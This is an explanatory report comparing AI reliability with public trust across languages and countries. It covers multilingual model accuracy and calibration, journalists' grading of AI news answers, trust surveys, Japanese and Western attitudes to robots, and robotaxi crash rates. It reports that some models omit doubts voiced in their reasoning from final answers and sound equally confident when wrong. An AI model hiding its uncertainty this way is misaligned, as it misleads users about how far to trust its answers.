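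Human translation does not guarantee quality. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) reports major defects in 38 of 144 items checked from a professionally translated version of MMLU. In 23 of those 38, the answer options no longer matched those in the original.

### Accuracy in newer models

The gap in accuracy between widely spoken languages has nearly closed in the best models. *Multilingual support*, a page by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives each model's score in 14 other languages as a percentage of its English score. The table compares Claude Fable 5.2, the most consistent across languages, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 with GPT-4o's results from 2024. The tests are related but not identical.

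| Score as a share of the English score | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 94% | 97.7% | 99.6% |
| German | 96% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| Japanese | 95% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| Mandarin | 94% | 97.7% | 99.6% |
| Swahili | | 94.0% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | | 87.0% | 98.5% |

Model performance has improved most in languages with little training data. Older Claude models' scores in Yoruba, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria, were 53% to 80% of their English scores, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, which used a different translation of the test.

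Reporting a model's score in each language as a percentage of its English score can understate the gaps users experience, because users notice errors. If both Claude models got 90% of questions right in English, Fable's error rate would rise from 10% to about 11% in Yoruba, while Haiku's would more than double, to about 22%. A Yoruba speaker has much more to gain from the larger model than a French speaker does.

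Small open models still have large gaps in accuracy between languages. Yeom and colleagues tested ten models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, several of them from 2024, and found accuracy about 20 percentage points lower on questions in Hindi than on the same questions in English. Scoring the answers with an automated judge that marked too many wrong answers as correct would have reduced the measured gap to about 4 points.

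### Confidence in newer models

Anthropic's page covers accuracy but not confidence. Du and colleagues measured both in 25 open models from late 2026. These models choose among fixed options and give each a probability. Software can act on these probabilities directly, for example by blocking a request that is probably harmful. Confidence here is a number rather than a phrase, but the question is still whether it falls when accuracy does.

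Averaged over 13 languages, accuracy was 3.5 points lower than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. Du and colleagues then set a confidence threshold for each model so that 95% of the English answers above it were correct, and applied the same threshold to the other languages. The last column shows how many of the answers above the threshold were wrong.

| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Wrong answers above the threshold |
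|---|---|---|---|
| English | | | 5.0% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 6.4% |
| French | −1.8 | −0.9 | 6.5% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 6.9% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 7.6% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 8.7% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 9.4% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 10.0% |

The last column is similar to the overconfidence rate that Rathi and colleagues measured. In French and German, these models made about 1.3 times as many confident mistakes as in English, not far below GPT-4o's factors of about 1.4. In Tamil, they made twice as many as in English. Even a modest loss of accuracy can produce a large relative increase in confident mistakes if confidence doesn't also fall.

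Individual products differ widely from these averages. The eight models built on Qwen3.8 each lost between 14 and 18 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 3 and 6. Two Tamil speakers who use different products could therefore judge AI's accuracy very differently, and each could be right about the product they use.

Developers can correct the problem by setting a separate threshold for each language. Du and colleagues found that this takes a few hundred questions with known answers. But restoring 95% accuracy in Tamil means accepting only 60% of the models' answers, compared with 85% in English, so Tamil speakers get either more mistakes or fewer answers.

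A 2022 study cited in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) found worse calibration in languages with little training data and in those structurally unlike English. *Shared Doubt* (2026) tested two models with 8 billion parameters in six languages. Performance was strongest in English and declined in languages less related to it and presumably rarer in the training data. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), the average confidence of Meta's Llama 3 was within 2.5 points of its accuracy in English, but its accuracy was lower in most other languages.

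There is also some evidence that models express less confidence when the text isn't in English. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) reports that when models judged how difficult texts were to read, their average stated confidence was 0.77 for texts in other languages and 0.81 for English texts. In at least one comparison, between English and French, this lower confidence looked like underconfidence. But the models rarely rated their confidence below 7 on a scale from 1 to 9, even for Greek textbooks, on which they did badly.

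A model's confidence in Japanese or Hindi can depend on which parts of the exchange are in that language. Yeom and colleagues varied the languages of the question, the requested answer, and the instruction asking the model whether its answer was correct. Changing only the language of that instruction shifted calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, by up to 4 points, although the answers were identical. Rathi and colleagues changed the languages of the question and answer together, so their results can't show whether GPT-4o's extra Japanese mistakes came from reading Japanese or writing it.

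### Doubts that do not reach the user

Many newer models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer, and the answer can omit doubts expressed in the reasoning. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, studied wrong answers to school-level maths problems in ten languages. For one 8-billion-parameter model, 292 of 346 wrong answers involved a misunderstanding of the question, compared with 59 of 142 for a 120-billion-parameter model. The models often expressed doubt about the question's meaning in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer.

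In one Swahili problem, a family adopts 7 kittens. One of its cats then has three times that number, and another cat has 12, so the total is 7 + 21 + 12 = 40. The model's reasoning included doubts about what several phrases meant, and it misread the problem as saying that the first cat had three times as many kittens as the second. It answered 55, with a short calculation and no warning that it was unsure of the wording. A Swahili speaker who saw only the answer could not have known that the model had trouble with the language. An English speaker would have been less likely to need such a warning.

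Current chatbots still word their answers differently in different languages. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, analysed 309,815 conversations in 20 languages, adjusting for what users asked about and how they asked. Claude was most likely to acknowledge its own uncertainty and errors in Dutch, and most likely to give a polished, confident answer in Indonesian. It was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian, so two people asking about the same business plan in Hindi and Russian might come away with different ideas of how good it was. Claude labelled the conversations, and Anthropic did not measure the effect on users. Part of the variation may suit local manners, as hedging does in Japanese.

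### Language and national trust

In the 47-country survey, people in India and Nigeria trusted AI more than people in Germany and France did, even though models make more mistakes in Hindi, Tamil and Yoruba than in German and French. Differences in quality between languages are therefore a poor explanation for the national ranking, and if anything they make it harder to explain.

Many of the Indians and Nigerians who answer online surveys probably use AI in English, so their experience of it may be much the same as Americans'. People who can't switch to English are the most exposed to confident mistakes in Tamil or Yoruba, and online surveys are least likely to reach them.

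## AI assistants answering questions about the news

News is one of the few subjects on which researchers have measured both AI assistants' errors and the public's trust in several countries. In 2025 journalists in 18 countries graded AI answers about current affairs for the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The Reuters Institute, a centre for journalism research at Oxford University, asks people in some of the same countries whether they use and trust such answers. Together, these studies come close to testing whether people trust AI answers more in countries where the answers are more reliable, but the EBU did not publish error rates by country.

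### How journalists graded the answers

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters working in 14 languages put the same 30 questions to each assistant. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organisers did not pick them to cause mistakes. Each broadcaster also told the assistants to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible.

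Then 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked for problems with accuracy, sourcing, context, opinions presented as facts, and editorialising (adding judgements that the source did not make). They rated each problem as minor or significant, counting an inaccuracy as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and a problem of some kind in 81%.

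| Answers with a significant problem | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Factual accuracy | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the most problems overall but the fewest significant factual errors. Its answers often had no links, or cited sources that did not support the claims. Readers might reasonably have found it the most accurate of the four assistants or the worst, depending on whether they tried to check its sources. Without Gemini, the overall problem rate falls from 45% to about 34%. Factual error rates are more suitable than overall problem rates for comparison with surveys that ask whether people think AI is accurate.

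The rate of significant problems also depends on the question. 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll from the earthquake in Myanmar. Assistants often gave outdated facts. ChatGPT in Swedish, and Copilot and Gemini in Dutch, named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, though Copilot's answer also gave the date he died.

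Users would have had trouble noticing many of these errors. The assistants refused to answer only 0.5% of questions, and several broadcasters complained that the answers sounded equally confident whether right or wrong. Some journalists needed hours to check a single answer, so ordinary users would learn little from experience about how much to trust the assistants.

### Why error rates differed between broadcasters

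One broadcaster graded answers in two languages, so there are 23 sets of grades. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across the sets, and the share with a significant accuracy problem ranged from 8% to 40%. Each set contains about 120 answers. If the true rate of significant problems were 45% everywhere, chance would typically spread 23 sets of this size from about 36% to 54%, so the differences are too large to be chance alone.

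Differences between countries or languages may still be weak evidence about the assistants. Each broadcaster's journalists graded only the answers to their own prompts, so a high rate of significant problems could mean either that the assistants did badly in that language or that the newsroom graded strictly. Overall, 45% of answers had significant problems and about 36% had only minor ones. A newsroom with the same mix of answers that graded half of the minor problems as significant would report a rate of 63% instead of 45%. The organisers trained the graders and checked their work, but the EBU accepts that differences in strictness probably remain, and warns that it did not design the study to compare countries or languages.

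Results from two broadcasters that tested in English suggest that language isn't the whole explanation. The BBC found significant problems in 37% of the answers it evaluated. Germany's international broadcaster DW found them in 53%, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Chatbots Get Nearly Half of News Content Wrong, Study Finds*. The two newsrooms asked the assistants to draw on different websites, and the BBC figure includes extra questions about British news.

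Every assistant made serious mistakes for every broadcaster, and in that sense the EBU (2025) is right to describe the problem in a press release as systemic and "not tied to language, market or AI assistant". But the frequency of mistakes varied. Answers in English, for instance, were less likely than others to have no source links.

### Newer evidence on reliability

These figures describe products from mid-2025, when ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o. The assistants were already improving. An earlier BBC study found significant problems in 51% of answers from December 2024, compared with the BBC's 37% six months later. The first study used paid versions of three assistants and the second used free ones, which may hide some of the improvement. But the second also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which may exaggerate it.

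The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). In a newer test, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Rejecting a known falsehood is a different task from summarising the day's news, so this test doesn't show whether the 45% figure has changed.

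### Who trusts AI for news

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) surveyed people in Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. One of its researchers, Simon (2026), reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that in the six countries with earlier data, 51% of people now use a conversational AI system every week (49% in the United States). Only 9% use one for news, up from 3% in 2024. Many more come across AI answers without looking for them; 57% had seen an AI summary in search results in the past week.

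Across the nine countries, 72% of those who used AI for news trusted it. But when Simon and his colleagues asked why people use AI, 64% chose speed and ease, and only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than they got elsewhere.

We can't judge whether the 72% is too high by comparing it with the error rates, because the 72% is a share of people and the error rates are shares of answers. If everyone mildly trusted a system that was right 60% of the time, the share of people trusting it would be 100%, yet they might all be well calibrated. People may also ask AI mainly about stories it handles well.

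The Reuters Institute's larger annual survey found less trust. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 20% of people worldwide trust news from AI chatbots and 10% get news from them weekly. Trust is 44% among users and 17% among non-users. The gap between 44% and 72% may come from differences in the countries surveyed or in the wording of the questions, since people can trust the answers they have received without trusting chatbots in general.

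Countries where more people trust chatbots for news also use them more, partly because users trust them more than non-users do. If 44% of users and 17% of non-users in every country trusted them, 22% of people would trust them in a country where 20% were users, and 18% in a country where 5% were. Any wider gap between two such countries would need another explanation. Growth in use has come mostly from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe, while reported use did not increase in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Germany in 2026.

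### Why errors and trust cannot be matched by country

Five countries appear in both the EBU study and the Reuters Institute's nine-country survey: Finland, France, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only the United Kingdom has an error rate to compare with trust, the BBC's 37%, because the EBU gives the range across the 23 sets of grades without naming the broadcasters. Separate BBC research found that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trust AI to summarise information accurately.

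With DW's result and the national trust scores from the 47-country survey, we can compare Britain and Germany. Britain had fewer errors (37% against 53%) and more trust in AI (42% against 32%), as we'd expect if trust followed reliability. But two countries would show this pattern half the time by chance, and DW's English answers are a poor guide to what Germans read.

Publishing the error rates for all 18 countries in the EBU study would make it easier to detect a relationship between errors and trust. A correlation across five countries has to be stronger than about 0.88 to be statistically significant, but across 18 countries about 0.47 would be enough. The journalists would still need a common grading standard, which the organisers could check by having every newsroom grade the same translated answers. The study would also need broadcasters from more regions, since it covered no country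 in Africa, Latin America or East Asia.

Researchers could also use the graded answers for a more direct test, by showing people in each country a mix of good and bad ones and asking which they believe. This would measure how sensitive people are to reliability without requiring error rates by country.

### Denmark and Romania

*Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) compares the EU countries with the highest and lowest use of generative AI. Its usage figures come from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, which surveys the whole population aged 16 to 74. Its figures on trust in AI come from the Melbourne survey's online panels, and its figures on institutions and on attitudes to AI at work come from Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion survey.

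| | Source | Denmark | Romania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used generative AI in the past three months | Eurostat | 48.4% | 17.8% |
| Use AI at least every few months | Melbourne | 57% | 62% |
| Average trust in AI (1 to 7) | Melbourne | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Willing to trust AI | Melbourne | 41% | 45% |
| Think AI laws and safeguards are adequate | Melbourne | 36% | 47% |
| Confident in government's use of AI | Melbourne | about 71% | about 43% |
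| Trust the national parliament | Eurobarometer | 67% | 25% |
| Positive about robots and AI at work | Eurobarometer | 86% | 55% |

Danes are almost three times as likely as Romanians to have used generative AI, but they don't trust AI more than Romanians do. Lucau and colleagues think the gap in use has more to do with digital skills and opportunities to use AI at work or in education than with trust. 5% of Romanians had used generative AI for work, compared with 27% of Danes.

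However, the contrast between use and trust depends on comparing different groups of people. In the Melbourne panels, Romanians both use and trust AI slightly more than Danes do. The Romanian panel was unusually educated, with 56% holding a degree. Eurostat found that 43% of highly educated Romanians aged 25 to 64 had used generative AI, compared with 3% of the least educated.

If 60% of AI users and 20% of non-users trusted AI in both countries, trust in the Melbourne panels would be 45% in Romania and 43% in Denmark, close to the real results. With Eurostat's rates of use, it would be 27% in Romania and 39% in Denmark. The 60% and 20% are invented, and Eurostat counts only generative AI, but the example shows that Danes as a whole could easily trust AI more than Romanians do. The effect would be smaller if using AI had little to do with trusting it, as one Danish study cited by Lucau and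 colleagues found. Another Danish index of trust in AI stayed at 0.41 while private use rose from 33% to 62%.

The finding about institutions is better supported, because it also appears within the Melbourne panels. Danes in those panels were far more confident than Romanians in their government's use of AI but trusted AI no more than Romanians did, so general faith in the state can't be enough to produce trust in AI. Romanians were more likely to consider AI safeguards adequate, which fits the survey's worldwide link between confidence in safeguards and trust in AI, whichever causes the other.

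### Whether disclosing AI use helps people judge it

Newsrooms and regulators often propose labels to tell people when AI was involved, and the EU's AI Act requires disclosure in some cases. Across the nine countries the Reuters Institute surveyed, 24% of people had seen such a label in the past week. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* that only 12% are comfortable with news made entirely by AI, so people would have reason to care about labels.

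Lucau and colleagues review several experiments on disclosing AI use. In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, people who disclosed that they had used AI lost trust, which the researchers attribute to a loss of perceived legitimacy. Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese found a similar loss for journalistic tasks, and Morosoli and colleagues found a loss of credibility. In advertising, Koning and Voorveld found effects in both directions.

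A loss of trust can be good calibration. Readers who assumed that a careful journalist wrote an article should trust it less once they learn that an error-prone system wrote it. But a label that only says "made with AI" is the same on a good article and a bad one. Suppose readers rate their trust in an accurate article at 80 out of 100 and in an inaccurate one at 70. If the label lowers each rating by 15 points, to 65 and 55, readers are no better at telling the two apart. In the simple model of trust, the label has lowered the baseline and left the sensitivity unchanged.

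Labels could raise sensitivity if they included details about the particular article, such as whether AI translated or wrote it, who checked it and where its claims came from. In focus groups run by Cools and colleagues, people asked for this kind of detail when AI had played a substantial part. A test of whether the detail helps would need to vary the accuracy of the articles as well as the label, because a fall in average trust can't show this.

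Someone who opens ChatGPT already knows that the answer comes from AI, so labelling it as AI-generated adds little. Links that support each claim would be more useful, and so would a warning when a story is changing quickly. Without them, people may blame the news source for the AI's mistakes. In the BBC's research, 42% of British adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

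Lucau and colleagues note that the evidence on disclosure comes from American, Dutch and British participants. It therefore can't show whether a label would reduce trust in a newsroom more in Denmark, where 72% of people trust the news, than in a country where most people already doubt it.

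## Robots and artificial partners in Japan, Germany and the United States

Recent experiments give only narrow support to the well-known claim that people in Japan accept robots more readily than people in the West do. In an economic game, Americans took advantage of a cooperative AI partner far more often than Japanese participants did, but the Japanese participants trusted the AI no more than the Americans did. In a separate survey, Japanese people were slightly less willing than Germans to have a cleaning robot in their city.

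### Why Japan might be different

*Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* (Yam, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed defence of the claim. It starts from animism, the belief that spirits inhabit animals, objects and places, which early societies in both East and West probably shared. Shinto and Buddhism kept much of this outlook, and over 80% of Japanese people still take part in some Shinto practices. Western traditions came to treat humans as exceptional. Medieval Christians, for example, ranked everything in a "great chain of being" from rocks up through plants, animals, humans and angels to God. Yam and colleagues argue that people in Japan therefore see robots as part of the natural world, while people in the West see them as outsiders that threaten their jobs and their sense of being special.

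Naho Kitano also defends the religious explanation, according to a summary in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022). Kitano adds that Japanese people assume designers will make robots respect society's values. That assumption resembles confidence in institutions more than belief in spirits.

Other explanations involve fiction, industry and demography. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) suggests that Japanese people may associate robots with Astro Boy, a heroic manga character, and so be less hesitant to live with them. *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (2014) points to Japan's industrial history, in which mechanisation, especially after the Second World War, brought spectacular growth without the upheaval of Europe's industrial revolution. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) summarises work by Danit Gal, who cites robot-friendly media, animism, and the hope that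 robots will care for an ageing population and revive a slowing economy.

Animism should make people treat machines more considerately, whereas fiction about friendly robots should make them expect machines to behave well. An ageing population gives a country a reason to buy robots even if nobody likes them. *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction*, a 2026 review, links Japan's care robots to government policy on ageing and labour shortages. *Global AI Ethics* reports that most Japanese families are rather unwilling to use robots to care for elderly relatives. The number of robots in Japan is therefore poor evidence of what people there think of them.

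### Contradictory surveys of attitudes

Surveys have found Japanese people both more and less positive about robots than Westerners. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies in which Japanese participants were more positive than British ones, more worried about robots' effect on society than Americans, and less trusting of robots than Germans. In *Walking in the uncanny valley*, French participants felt warmer towards robots, and safer with them, than Japanese participants did. By contrast, *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots* (Castelo and Sarvary, 2022) reports differences between Americans and Japanese people that fit the cultural explanation.

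Lim, Rooksby and Cross (2020) reviewed two decades of research on cultural differences in how people respond to robots in *Social Robots on a Global Stage*. Cross writes in the Goethe-Institut's *Culture shock in the robot age* that we cannot conclude that Japanese culture caused the country's acceptance of robots.

Diana and colleagues' own experiments show how inconsistent the differences can be. In each of two experiments, about 160 Dutch and Japanese people filled in a questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots, then took a test of how quickly they could pair pictures of robots and humans with good and bad words. On the questionnaire, the Japanese participants were somewhat more positive overall, but the difference narrowly missed significance in the first experiment and was weaker in the second. The topic on which the countries differed also changed, from robots with emotions to interacting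 with robots. In the speed test, people in both countries slightly favoured humans over robots, and the countries did not differ significantly.

### Exploiting a cooperative partner

Games played for money show how people treat a machine when fairness costs them something. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) compared 600 people recruited in Japan with 604 Americans from an earlier study. Each person played one game once, knowing whether the other player was a human or an AI.

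In the Trust game, the first player can either stop, which gives both players 30 points, or cooperate. If the first player cooperates, the second player chooses between 70 points each and a selfish outcome of 100 points for themselves and none for the first player. Exploiting a partner here means choosing the selfish outcome.

If the first player thinks the second will share with probability *p*, cooperating earns 70*p* points on average, which is more than the safe 30 when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43%. Cooperating as first player therefore takes trust. The second player already knows that the first has cooperated and risks nothing by sharing, so this choice measures fairness rather than trust.

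The other game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, combines trust and fairness because both players choose at the same time. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each is tempted to defect if the other cooperates. A player may also defect out of fear, since cooperating with a defector earns nothing.

| Share who cooperated | Japan, with human | Japan, with AI | US, with human | US, with AI |
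|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

First players in Japan and the United States were almost equally likely to trust the AI, but 66% of American second players exploited it, compared with 44% of Japanese second players. Americans also exploited the AI much more often than they exploited humans, while the 10-point gap among Japanese participants was small enough to be due to chance.

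The Prisoner's Dilemma gave weaker results. Among people who expected their partner to cooperate, 54% of Americans cooperated with the AI and 71% with a human, compared with 70% and 73% in Japan. But the gap between cooperation with humans and with the AI did not differ significantly between the two countries.

Karpus and colleagues describe exploitation of AI as "absent in Japan", a stronger claim than their evidence supports. When Japanese participants knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, they cooperated with 61% of AIs and 69% of humans across the two games. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference of that size, so Japanese people may well exploit machines somewhat more than humans. There is firmer evidence that they exploit machines less than Americans do, at least in the Trust game.

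Guilt may have restrained the Japanese participants, which would partly explain the difference. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, while Americans averaged 0.7 after exploiting an AI and 1.5 after exploiting a human. However, Karpus and colleagues measured guilt only after the game and call their explanations speculation. Japanese participants may have seen the AI as able to suffer, worried about their reputation, or imagined a person who would receive the AI's points.

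Nobody actually received those points, so the Americans who took an extra 30 hurt no one. Karpus and colleagues suggest that if their results hold outside the laboratory, driverless taxis will catch on in Tokyo before New York, because other road users will be less inclined to cut in front of them. But a taxi has passengers, and people share more with a computer when they know its earnings go to a human, so the game is limited in what it can predict about traffic.

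### A cleaning robot in a public place

Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, asked about robots that people pass in the street but have not chosen to use. In an online survey, 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan saw a picture of a self-driving cleaning robot about a metre tall and read a description of an encounter with it. They said whether they would accept such robots in their city and answered questions about trust, emotions and threats. The scales below run from 1 to 7, except the one for experience, which runs from 1 to 6.

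| Average score | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 5.74 | 5.44 |
| Trust | 5.25 | 5.00 |
| Expected enjoyment | 4.81 | 5.07 |
| Fear | 2.21 | 2.77 |
| Physical threat | 2.52 | 3.27 |
| Experience with robots | 2.34 | 1.93 |

Most people in both countries were happy to have the robot around. The differences in acceptance and trust were barely significant. Zeng and colleagues compared the countries on 21 measures, so chance alone would typically produce about one such difference. The differences in fear and perceived threat were much clearer. The Japanese participants also had less experience with robots than the Germans did, contrary to the idea that living in Japan gets people used to robots.

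A habit of answering near the middle of the scale could explain some of the pattern, because most of the Japanese averages in the table are closer to the middle than the German ones. If the Japanese participants had the same attitudes as the Germans but placed every answer 20% closer to the midpoint of 4, their averages would be 5.39 for acceptance and 5.00 for trust, almost the same as the real ones. Their average for physical threat would be 2.82, well below the real 3.27, so at least some of the extra wariness is probably genuine. The habit can't have affected every question equally, though, since the Japanese participants expected more enjoyment than the Germans did.

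Zeng and colleagues also used an algorithm to infer from survey answers which attitudes influence which. Social norms, meaning whether people thought others would approve of the robot, appeared to affect acceptance directly in both countries. The other direct influences were usefulness, interest and anger in Germany, and trust, surprise and fear in Japan. The researchers describe these as two national patterns, but they listed an influence only if it appeared in more than half of 5,000 resampled versions of the data, so one that appeared in 55% of the German versions and 45% of the Japanese ones would look like a national difference. When they included indirect effects, trust and social norms mattered most in both countries.

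### Who asked for an AI email draft

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Japanese and American participants wrote three emails to a boss, such as a request for leave at short notice, and could press a button to get an AI draft for two of them. Of the Japanese participants, 86 of 89 (97%) requested both drafts, compared with 89 of 139 Americans (64%). Among participants who asked for a draft, Americans kept slightly more of the AI's wording than Japanese participants did.

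Among participants who requested both drafts, the AI's wording made up about 89% of their emails in Japan and 94% in the United States. The ranking reverses when all participants are counted. If nobody else had used any AI text, the averages would be about 86% in Japan and 60% in the United States. The American figure is a little too low because some people requested one draft, but the Japanese participants probably still relied on the AI more overall, and the Americans who used it were a more selective group.

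Some of the Americans who requested neither draft said they wanted to express themselves genuinely, and one did not trust AI with "very intricate matters". The Japanese participants may have trusted AI more, found a delicate email to a superior harder to write, or been more likely to assume that the researchers wanted them to press the button. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

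### Cooperation, acceptance, trust and reliance

These results don't seem contradictory if they measure different attitudes. The table includes the 47-country survey, in which Japan had the second-lowest trust in AI.

| What was measured | Source | Japan | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust: willing to trust AI | 47-country survey | 28% | US 41%, Germany 32% |
| Trust: risked cooperating with an AI | Karpus and colleagues | 79% | US 78% |
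| Trust: score for a cleaning robot | Zeng and colleagues | 5.00 | Germany 5.25 |
| Acceptance: robot in one's city | Zeng and colleagues | 5.44 | Germany 5.74 |
| Cooperation: shared with an AI | Karpus and colleagues | 56% | US 34% |
| Reliance: requested both AI drafts | *AI-Generated Email Drafts* | 97% | US 64% |

Japan scores about the same or lower on all three measures of trust, and clearly higher only on cooperation and reliance. People can treat a machine fairly without expecting much of it, and they can use a machine's draft without fully trusting it because they plan to check it. The evidence therefore gives some support to the idea that Japanese people treat machines more considerately than Americans do, but very little to the idea that they trust machines more.

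Part of the disagreement could still come from differences in the samples and technology. The games took place in 2021, before ChatGPT, with an AI that researchers described as sensitive to outcomes much as humans are. The email drafts came from 2026 models, and participants saw the cleaning robot in a picture. Nobody has given the same Japanese participants all of these tasks, so we can't tell whether the people who share with an AI are also the ones who distrust it.

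### Differences within each country

People within each country also differ widely, which national averages don't show. In the robot survey, Germany's average acceptance was 0.3 points higher than Japan's, but individual answers typically differed from their country's average by more than a point. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen German would be more accepting than a randomly chosen Japanese person only about 56% of the time. Even in the Trust game, where the national difference was large, 44% of Japanese second players exploited the AI and 34% of Americans did not.

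Two samples from the same country can differ as much as samples from different countries. Diana and colleagues' Dutch participants averaged 20 years old in the first experiment and 43 in the second. By the published totals, the younger Dutch group scored 7.5 points higher than the older one on negative attitudes to robots, compared with a gap of 5.6 points between the Dutch and Japanese groups in the first experiment. Diana and colleagues also cite a study in which people's individualist or collectivist values predicted their attitudes to robots better than their nationality did.

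### Explaining any result by culture

Researchers can find a cultural explanation for almost any result once they know it. Earlier studies found that Japanese people were more negative about robots than people elsewhere, and the researchers suggested that Japanese people had learned robots' limits by living among them. Diana and colleagues found the opposite and wrote that "the explanation might in fact be the same", since familiarity can also make robots seem normal. Familiarity fits both results equally well, so neither is evidence for it.

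The email experiment has the same weakness. Its researchers had not planned to study how many people would request a draft. They suggest that Japanese participants requested drafts more often than Americans because fewer people in Japan are mainly concerned about AI (28%, against 50% in the United States, according to Pew Research Center). If the Americans had requested more drafts, the researchers could have cited the 47-country survey instead, in which Americans reported higher trust.

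Karpus and colleagues did better by registering their predictions before collecting data. They expected Japanese participants to exploit the AI, though possibly less than Americans did, and listed equal exploitation in both countries as a rival prediction. The data favoured less exploitation in Japan. The study is a good test of whether the countries differ, but it doesn't test why, because the researchers defined culture only as the country where people lived.

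Researchers could test the religious explanation by measuring each person's animistic beliefs and checking whether people who hold them treat machines better than others in their country do. Karpus and colleagues recorded only how religious each participant was, which made no systematic difference. Comparing more countries would also help. Yam and colleagues apply their argument to Asia generally, but Karpus and colleagues cite a study in which people in China found it more acceptable to mistreat self-driving vehicles than vehicles with human drivers.

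### What a test of calibration would need

None of these studies varied how reliable the machine was, so they cannot show whether people in one country adjust their trust better than people in another. The cleaning-robot survey measured expectations formed from a picture and a description, which is useful evidence about baseline trust. The email experiment varied only style. Japanese participants' emails had 3.7 fewer markers of politeness and indirectness per 100 words when they used the direct draft than when they wrote alone. A Japanese boss might have found those emails rude, which would mean the writers relied on the draft too much, but the experiment did not have bosses read them.

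Karpus and colleagues came closest to measuring calibrated trust, because their AI had a known rate of cooperation. In Japan, it shared 66% of the time as second player, the same rate as the human participants. First players who cooperated with it earned 46 points on average, compared with 30 for stopping, so the 79% who cooperated made the more profitable choice.

Researchers could use this game to test calibration by having the AI share 20% of the time with some first players and 80% with others, over enough rounds for people to learn the rate. Cooperating would earn an average of 14 points with the 20% AI and 56 with the 80% AI, so well-calibrated players would learn to stop with the 20% AI and cooperate with the 80% AI. The difference in cooperation rates between the two groups would measure sensitivity to reliability, which researchers could compare between Japan and the United States.

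## Robotaxis, their safety records and the pace of adoption

Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, are among the few AI products whose reliability outsiders can check in detail, at least in the United States, where operators have to report their crashes. Cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, crash far less often than human drivers in the same areas, yet most Americans say they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car. In China, the main operator's safety claims are harder to check, but people seem more willing than Americans to accept the cars. Riding in a robotaxi does little to help people judge how much to trust it, because fatal crashes are too rare for passengers to learn their frequency from experience.

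### Safety records in three countries

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
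| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the driver's own vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

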